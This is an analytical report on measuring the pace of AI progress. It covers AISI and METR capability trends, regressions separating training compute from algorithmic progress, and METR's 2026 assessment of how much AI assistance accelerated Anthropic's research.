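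AISI had checked whether its trend depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check could not show whether later models would stay near the trend, because it could not detect a change that had affected none of the models in the data. AISI says it is unclear whether the two newer models are isolated exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

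The tasks also limit how well the newest models can be measured. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task, and without this cap the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The cap keeps old and new models comparable, but it understates what newer models can do, because they gain more from extra tokens. With more tokens, progress may therefore have been faster than the published trend.

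AISI notes that METR's data give a similar doubling time, 4.2 months at 80% reliability since late 2024. The two organisations use different tasks but many of the same models, so both trends would speed up if a few unusually strong releases happened to come close together.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later, harder test on a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration will slow down.

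This was also a missed forecast. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the test had been expected to remain unsolved until the following year. The result shows that the forecast was too slow, but not how much the pace had changed, because on a test that a model either solves or fails, steady improvement looks like a sudden jump once it crosses the threshold. Narayan added that AI is now helping to improve itself, which may be true, but neither model's success on the network is evidence of it.

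Counts of real incidents would be closer to the harm that governments care about, but they also depend on the share of incidents that someone notices and reports. If incidents rise by half while the reported share grows from 10% to 20%, the count triples. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Such attacks probably attract more attention now than they would have in 2023, so a rising count could reflect more attacks, better detection or more interest from journalists. An analyst would need a separate measure of reporting effort before relating the count to any driver of AI progress.

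### Good forecasts from the wrong drivers

All these checks test whether a past pace continued, and a forecaster can get the pace right while attributing it to the wrong input. For example, one analyst might attribute all 15.5 points of yearly ECI progress to training compute, which grows fivefold a year, while another attributes 8 points to compute and 7.5 to reinforcement learning. If both inputs keep growing as before, the two analysts make the same forecast for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's score supports both explanations equally.

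The two analysts disagree only if the inputs stop growing together. If compute growth slowed to twofold a year and reinforcement learning continued as before, the first analyst would expect 6.7 points a year and the second 10.9. Later data could then show which forecast was closer, if developers published enough about both inputs to show what had changed.

The prediction that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning runs out of room to grow, can't be settled yet. The ECI showed no slowdown up to September 2026, which is slight evidence against an early slowdown, but the predicted period isn't over and another input could have offset a smaller contribution from reinforcement learning.

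The accuracy of the simple trends also makes it harder to show that data on any driver improves predictions. The bent line missed the five later records by only 0.7 points on average, without using any data on compute, algorithms or reinforcement learning. A regression with the right drivers could reduce that average miss by at most 0.7 points. This is less than the error in the scores, since the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score extends about three points in each direction. The regression's advantage would therefore not be detectable until the pace changed again.

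## Separating compute from algorithmic progress

Two analysts who agree on the pace of progress can settle what caused it only if they know how much extra training compute is worth. The usual approach writes capability as a function of compute and time:

capability = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + c × time + error

Here b is the number of points gained from ten times more compute, and c is the number of points gained each year at constant compute. Analysts read c as algorithmic progress and usually express it as a saving in compute:

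yearly gain in compute efficiency = 10^(c / b)

This figure depends heavily on b. Suppose that each year the best ECI score rises by 15 points and training compute grows fivefold, which adds 0.7 to the base-10 logarithm of compute.

| Points per tenfold increase in compute (b) | Points a year from compute | Points a year left over (c) | Yearly gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 200-fold |
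| 10 | 7 | 8 | 6.3-fold |
| 15 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 2-fold |

All three rows describe the same frontier, but they disagree about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares the part of AI progress that compute does not explain to the Solow residual. In 1957 Robert Solow subtracted the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output and attributed the rest to technology. Economists usually take the weight on capital from its share of national income, so they do not have to estimate it from the growth series. AI has no such income share, and the nearest substitute is a scaling law, which relates performance to compute among models trained with the same recipe.

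Cunningham and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of training text and heavy spending on data for later training stages. Gains from AI help with research would also be counted in the residual.

### Collinearity in numbers

Frontier compute has grown at a fairly steady rate, so its logarithm is almost a straight line in time. If r is the correlation between log compute and time, the variance of each coefficient is larger than it would be with uncorrelated predictors by a factor of

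1 / (1 − r²)

The variance inflation factor is about 5 at r = 0.9 and about 50 at r = 0.99. A factor of 50 makes the margins of error about seven times as wide as they would be at r = 0.

If 18 record-holders are spread evenly over 39 months, with a typical error of 1.5 points in each score, a correlation of 0.99 between compute and time means that each model's compute is typically within about 25% of the trend line. The standard error of b is then 3.6 points, compared with 0.5 if compute and time were unrelated. An estimate of 10 for b would have a 95% interval of about 2.4 to 17.6. At an overall pace of 15 points a year, that interval implies that compute efficiency improves anywhere from 1.4-fold to more than 300,000-fold a year. The regression still estimates the overall pace well, because errors in b and c offset each other.

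More variation in compute around its trend would help. If models typically differed from the trend by a factor of two, the correlation would fall to about 0.92 and the variance factor to about six. But outsiders have to estimate the compute of most closed models, and those estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. In that case, half of the apparent variation around the trend would be error, and the regression would give about half the true b. Errors like this tend to exaggerate algorithmic progress. If the true b were 10, the estimate would be 5, and the 6.3-fold gain in the table would become 200-fold.

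### Estimates from models of many sizes

Models away from the frontier break the link between compute and time, because developers release small and large models in the same month. The earliest large study of this kind for language models was by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with results on three standard collections of text. The measure of performance was the loss, the error a model makes in predicting the next token (lower is better). They fitted

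loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

where N_eff and D_eff are the effective numbers of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and training tokens. Each equals the actual number multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the release date. A later model thus performs like an older one with more parameters and more data. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than algorithms did.

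Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted held-out observations. Some versions let the exponents α and β change over time, so that extra parameters or data became more or less valuable. The version they chose kept the exponents constant and had an R² of about 0.91 on the held-out data, while the alternatives typically scored between 0.88 and 0.91. Even 231 models spanning eight orders of magnitude of compute were barely enough to distinguish constant returns from changing ones.

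In their later paper behind the ECI method, Ho and colleagues estimated the compute slope from data outside the frontier series, much as economists take capital's weight from its income share. They used Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with broadly the same algorithms and data. They estimated a slope within each family and averaged the three. They then subtracted the effect of compute from each model's score and fitted a time trend to what remained. Their central estimate was that compute efficiency improved sixfold a year.

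The range around that estimate extends from no gain to a 50-fold gain, largely because the three slopes differ. They are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 units of capability per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The Llama 3.1 slope implies a 20-fold gain a year, while the other two imply fourfold and fivefold gains. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

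The result looks less uncertain in units of capability. At constant compute, the score would rise by about 0.3 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. The total frontier pace is 0.55, so algorithms would account for roughly half of it. Converting this into compute savings makes the range far wider, because it requires dividing by an uncertain slope and then exponentiating.

The average slope also needs to hold for other developers' models. Converted to the ECI scale, it is about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a slope across all models in Epoch AI's data, equivalent to about 15 points. A slope across models of different ages can attribute some algorithmic progress to compute, because newer models tend to have more compute and better algorithms. At the current frontier pace, the yearly algorithmic gain is ninefold with a slope of 9 points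 and twofold with a slope of 15.

### Developer effects and the cost of adding small models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated compute from shared progress and from each developer's own advantages. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Their regression is

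log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect represents shared algorithmic progress, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score). It rose by 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The compute coefficient is 0.79, so this rise is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5-fold. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, the gain is about 3.5-fold a year.

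All of that gain appeared by the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024), when the estimated effect was 0.70. The estimates show no further shared progress over the next nine months, even though frontier scores were rising quickly. One possible reason is that Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on run-time compute.

Compute contributed the most to progress at the frontier. The leading model's score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3. But the figure for compute relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. When Mertens and colleagues removed the models with such estimates, the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3. Compute was still the largest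 factor, contributing 1.5, compared with a total rise of 1.8 implied by the scores of Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek V3.

The slope also changes with the sample. The next table lists the published compute coefficients and the shared efficiency gain each implies between the first and last periods.

| Sample | Models | Compute coefficient | Implied shared gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
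| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 51-fold |

The period effects behind the 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold figures are not statistically different from zero. The 51-fold figure comes mainly from a low compute coefficient, which could mean that extra compute helps large models less. It could also reflect measurement error, since outsiders have to guess the compute of the large closed models. Either way, a slope estimated precisely from small models can be wrong for the frontier.

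Small models introduce another bias because the data omit some of the compute used to produce them. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large "teacher" model, or prune a large model and retrain it briefly. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers. The efficient model in that comparison is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by pruning a larger model. Its listed compute is enough to train a model of its size on only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure evidently excludes the original model's training. The same problem may affect the estimated developer effects. Microsoft appears to use compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers, but Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of a developer's own technology.

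Selection can also bias the estimates. A small model may attract attention and enter a dataset because it does unusually well for its size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for the correlation between compute and measured efficiency could reduce the 2024 estimate of total progress about tenfold.

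### Training experiments

In an experiment, the researcher chooses the algorithm and the amount of compute separately, so neither has to depend on the date. A 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. To try to account for this gain, Gundlach and colleagues reversed or replaced known innovations and measured how much more compute a model then needed to reach the same loss.

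The experiments began with a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind current language models and lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones. Moving a normalisation step from after each layer to before it saved the most compute, reducing it by a factor of 1.87. A newer optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of encoding word order by 1.44. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference.

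Multiplying gains measured separately overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four post-2017 changes reversed. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but curves fitted to both versions showed the modern one to be only 1.33 times as efficient. (Comparing individual training runs gave 2.7, so the measurement is rough.) When they included the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence and carries forward a running summary, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Removing a component from a system designed around it may reduce efficiency by more than researchers gained when they first added it.

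To see whether the gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They fitted the same kind of curve to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model could eliminate. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the two Transformers improve with scale at nearly the same rate and the LSTM improves more slowly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The exponents imply that each tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute slightly more than doubles its compute advantage over the LSTM.

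The second scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Under the Kaplan scaling guidance of 2020, most additional compute went into more parameters. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that parameters and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change using the published Chinchilla formula, without testing it experimentally. By their equation, the gain is a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The calculation assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice, which is unclear for many models.

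| Change | Gain in efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern Transformer | 1.33 | Small-scale training runs |
| LSTM to modern Transformer, at a loss of 5.3 | 7.9 | Small-scale training runs |
| LSTM to early Transformer, at 2023 compute | 352 | Extrapolated training curves |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, at 2023 compute | 3.7 | Calculated from a published formula |
| Changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | Training runs, plus a published estimate for one technique |
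| Total at 2023 compute | 3,360 | Product of the last three gains |

The two scale-dependent changes multiply to a factor of 1,309. On a logarithmic scale, this is 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, but only 72% of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. They suggest that the factor of 6.5 between those two gains could come from better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, many smaller innovations or an error in the exponents.

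The headline figure comes from extrapolating far beyond the measured models. The largest Transformer, with 29 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, would have taken about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues' total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two exponents changes by 25% either way, with the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range.

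The statistical margins of error on the exponents are at most 0.001, but they do not account for poor tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. With better tuning at larger sizes, the LSTM's curve might be steeper and the Transformer's extrapolated advantage much smaller. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale over the range tested, but much weaker evidence of how large that advantage was in 2023.

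### How scale-dependent algorithms make coefficients drift

When an algorithm's benefit grows with compute, a regression that leaves out which models use it will show compute's effect rising as developers adopt the algorithm. As in the earlier example of run-time compute and reinforcement learning, including the interaction would make the coefficients constant. Here the interaction is the product of algorithm use and log compute.

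That remedy requires data on each model's design, and developers of closed models publish little about theirs. If the analyst uses the date as a proxy for design, collinearity returns. When log compute is linear in time, its product with time is quadratic, so algorithms that steadily raise the value of compute would produce a smoothly accelerating frontier, much like the quadratic curve that fitted the ECI almost as well as a sharp bend did.

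Mertens and colleagues tested whether the compute coefficient changed by letting it differ across their three periods, a crude form of time-varying regression. The coefficient was 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third. They found no statistically significant change, but the increase of 0.16 from the first period to the third has a standard error of 0.19. Compute's effect could have fallen by a third or risen by more than four fifths, so the test provides little evidence about whether the effect was constant. The Llama slopes do not help either, since the newest family has the lowest slope.

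A wrong slope can also create apparent algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers that use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network handles each word. The algorithm stays the same across the series, and only compute grows. Compared with an LSTM of equal compute, these models gain about 63% in efficiency each year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, they are always about twice as efficient, so their yearly gain is zero. An analyst who took the value of compute from LSTMs would mistake the effect of growing compute for rapid algorithmic progress.

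Cunningham and colleagues give a formal version in their appendix. The conventional model is

C = A × T

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T training compute. As an extreme alternative, they propose

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. When compute (T) is below the level of algorithms (A), capability equals T², so a 1% increase in compute raises capability by about 2% and better algorithms add nothing. When T is above A, a 1% increase in either one raises capability by 1%, as in the conventional model.

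Suppose A stays at 100 while compute grows. The last column shows what an analyst using the conventional model would infer about algorithms by dividing capability by compute.

| Compute (T) | True algorithm quality (A) | Capability (C) | Inferred algorithm quality (C / T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |

A single fixed equation generated all the data, and the algorithms never changed. The analyst would mistakenly infer a tenfold improvement in algorithms followed by stagnation. A regression on compute alone would show a structural break, with compute's elasticity falling from 2 to 1.

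If compute is limited, capability in the conventional model still keeps rising as long as researchers find better algorithms, but in the alternative model it stops rising at T². Gundlach and colleagues therefore warn that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues regard the experiments as conclusive evidence against the conventional model. That conclusion seems too strong given the size of the extrapolation. But they also suggest that the pattern may have arisen because developers were expanding compute and so had reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. Under a lasting compute limit, researchers might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, and progress could continue. The past dependence on scale would then not reliably predict how a limit would affect progress.

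Evidence from small training runs is relevant to this reply but does not settle it. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Multiplying the retro-Transformer result from Gundlach and colleagues by their published estimates for mixture of experts, data and tokenisation gives a factor of only about 13. The larger figure runs to 2026 instead of 2023 and concerns a larger model, and faster chips also reduce training time. A fair test would train models with old and new recipes on the same chips at several fixed compute budgets, and would include recipes that researchers designed for the small budgets.

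## An outside assessment of what sped up one developer

Outsiders have to guess how much training compute most developers use, and they have almost no figures on reinforcement learning, hiring or AI help with research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, examined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with access to such figures. METR's staff asked whether the company's models had begun to improve faster and, if so, how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

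The public account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. Passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* show that it also saw training compute, estimates of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself.

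METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

In return for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Readers can see METR's conclusions and part of its reasoning but cannot redo the analysis.

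### How much faster the models improved

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is that the pace is roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. That baseline period begins around the time of the April 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found in the public index, so METR is describing a second acceleration.

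The interval understates the total uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave a lower estimate of 1.4. METR says this may be because its main analysis understates Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

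According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for its Haiku model put the estimate at about 1.7, and adding more recent internal models raised it to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. The increase in the estimate is small compared with the interval, but the added models also matter for judging whether the acceleration will last. Thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate.

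Suppose the old pace was 10 points a year. A single jump of 9 points on top of that would produce 19 points of progress in one year, and so would a pace 1.9 times as fast. The forecast for the following year would be 10 points after a single jump and 19 after a lasting change in pace. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Outsiders could not have seen this from released models.

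Inside access also let METR date models more accurately, by the day most employees got them instead of the day of public release. Public release dates can hide an acceleration if the delay before release is growing. If Anthropic gained 20 points in a year but the delay grew from one month to four, the public would see those 20 points spread over 15 months, a pace of 16 a year.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version was less firm, with a central estimate just below 2. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement error, so "less than two" misled readers about how close the estimate was to 2. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk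 Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Public data could not have supported that conclusion for a closed developer. But the conclusion does not rule out a change in what each unit of compute achieves, since some algorithms become more valuable as compute grows. Compute for experiments is a separate input, and more of it could speed up research even if training runs kept growing at the same rate.

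After setting aside compute growth, METR compared AI assistance with the remaining causes, such as hiring. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the largest factor. METR judged the interviews and surveys to be consistent with AI use having doubled the pace of progress. It subjectively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and said this estimate was substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

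Such a judgement resembles the residual in a growth decomposition, except that METR had direct testimony about how AI changed the work. That testimony makes AI assistance a plausible mechanism but does not show what Anthropic would have achieved without it. The estimates of algorithmic progress that might narrow the range are redacted.

METR also thinks the causes changed during the year. Factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, while AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. If the old pace was 1, and other factors added 0.5 to it in late 2025 and still do, but now make up only 20% of the gain, then the total gain is 2.5 and the pace is 3.5, which is above METR's range. So either those factors have faded or they never added that much. If they added 0.2 throughout and AI's contribution rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the pace went from 1.4 to 2 within the year, and a single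 slope fitted to the period since October 2025 would average over the change.

### What 80% of a doubling means

If the old pace was 1, a doubling adds 1. If the contributions add, AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. If they multiply, AI accounts for 80% of the logarithm of the doubling, and the pace without AI would be 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The next table applies both calculations to METR's central figure and to the two other figures METR would not find surprising.

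| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI, additive split | Pace without AI, multiplicative split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.25 |

The choice of split matters little when the total speedup is 1.3 times, but it matters more when the speedup is 3 times. For a doubling in speed, one split implies that AI assistance makes progress 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and the other implies 1.74 times. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the 80% figure.

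When drivers interact, their shares of a speedup can add up to more than 100%. Suppose AI assistance alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.5 and hiring alone would have raised it to 1.2, but the two together raised it to 2 because new researchers with AI tools can test many more ideas. Removing AI would then lower the pace by 0.8, or 80% of the gain, and removing hiring would lower it by 0.5, or 50%, for a total of 130%. Adding AI before the hiring, however, would have produced only 50% of the gain. A government considering limits on the use of AI in research needs the 80% figure, because it measures the loss from removing AI under present conditions.

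### Staff reports as evidence

In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double the gain reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Even if the answers were accurate, a 12-fold gain in each person's own work would not make models improve 12 times as fast. Suppose the work that AI speeds up once took 44% of the time needed to produce a better model, and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The total time falls to 0.56 + 0.44/12, or about 0.60 of what it was, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast. A sixfold gain would make it about 1.6 times as fast, so staff could truthfully report that AI had become twice as useful to them while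 the company's pace barely changed. An infinite gain would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast, unless AI also shortened the waiting.

The answers may not be accurate. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about overall risk. METR had reason to be wary, because programmers in its early-2025 trial had believed that AI tools sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

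*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the follow-up trial no longer gives a reliable signal. The researchers began it in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but many developers then declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who gain most from AI stay away, the measured benefit will be too small. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. They also could not measure time reliably when one person ran several AI agents at once.

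Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. His argument depends on a line of code being as useful as it was before 2025, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

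A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose code has a weight of one third in research output, which is a guess, and everything else is unchanged. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of 8 to the power 1/3, which is 2. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Neither result is an estimate of how fast the models improve, because a company can run more experiments and learn less from each.

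### Anthropic and the public frontier

The public ECI frontier shows no comparable doubling in pace. GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was almost exactly on the post-2024 trend. If the pace had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, the record would have been about 13 points higher. The two results are compatible because the frontier includes only released models and OpenAI set most of its records.

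Anthropic seems to have been catching up with the frontier. In Epoch AI's public scores, it rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 142.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, about 10 points a year, while the frontier rose by about 15 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, which implies almost 30 points a year since Claude Sonnet 4.5. These slopes are very rough because they rest on three models and mix two editions of the index, but they are consistent with METR's warning that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

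A company that starts behind can speed up by adopting methods its rivals already use. This speedup would not come from AI assistance, and it would end once the company had caught up. Internal records could show when Anthropic adopted each method, but outsiders can see little of this. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints in German the limitations METR lists. They include reasons the estimate could be too high, such as the slow early rate, causes other than AI, and the AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers. But METR also says that some growth rates may have risen further recently, that more automation could speed up progress again, and that the AECI has at times understated growth in real-world impact.

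Benchmark saturation adds to the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny notes that as Anthropic's benchmarks saturate, differences between the strongest models become harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in its evaluations of public models.

An industry total can also speed up when no company does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives the example of revenue. The combined revenue of frontier developers (excluding Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Anthropic's pace therefore can't be used as a measure of the frontier's, or the frontier's as a measure of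 Anthropic's.

### Feedback between better AI and faster research

If AI now speeds up AI research, better models could lead to faster research, which would produce still better models. According to an entry in METR's *Notes*, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham and colleagues models whether this feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham also writes for METR, so the paper and the assessment are not fully independent of each other.

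A simplified model shows what would have to be measured. Let r be the number of times algorithms double in quality for each doubling of research effort, and s the number of times effective research effort doubles for each doubling in the quality of algorithms, because better AI does more of the work. Once growth has settled,

growth of algorithms = r × growth of human research effort / (1 − r × s)

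AI help speeds up progress by a factor of 1 / (1 − r × s), where s is zero without AI help. If r × s is 0.5, progress is twice as fast. If it is 1 or more, growth never settles and the loop sustains itself even when human effort stays constant.

Under METR's central estimates, AI assistance makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If that pace had settled, r × s would be about 0.4, well below the threshold. But AI use at Anthropic is still growing, so 1.7 could be an early measurement of a loop that will keep accelerating. A single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish these cases, but measurements at several later dates could, because the pace would level off in the first case and keep rising in the second.

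Diminishing returns make r smaller, and a shortage of compute for experiments makes s smaller. METR had expected such limits to make a large acceleration unlikely. It found no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details. So far, AI has helped mainly by assisting researchers, with early signs of more autonomous work.

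### Criticism and replies

METR itself made the most obvious criticism of the redactions, which is that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold methods, but a weaker one to withhold a rough yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which would help outsiders judge the 80% without teaching anyone a technique. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the following weeks.

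Readers disagreed about how surprising the result was. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Thezvi thought the acceleration had been visible for some time, and pointed out that one forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team disagreed internally, and that the acceleration might be confined to tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

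In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far worse on real research work than benchmark trends imply. He finds that the length of task AI could handle within OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic because, he says, the company has not released comparable detail. His evidence therefore doesn't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, but it is a reason to doubt that doubling the pace on well-specified tasks doubles it on everything else.

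Comparable access to a second developer would do more to help assessors identify what caused the speedup than a longer stay at the first. Suppose two companies expand hiring and compute at similar rates, but one uses AI heavily in its research and the other hardly uses it. If the first company's pace doubles and the second's rises to 1.3 times its old rate, AI accounts for about 70% of the first company's gain, provided the two would otherwise have sped up equally. Nearly all of Anthropic's staff adopted AI tools during the same months that the company grew and its methods changed, so its own history doesn't allow this comparison.
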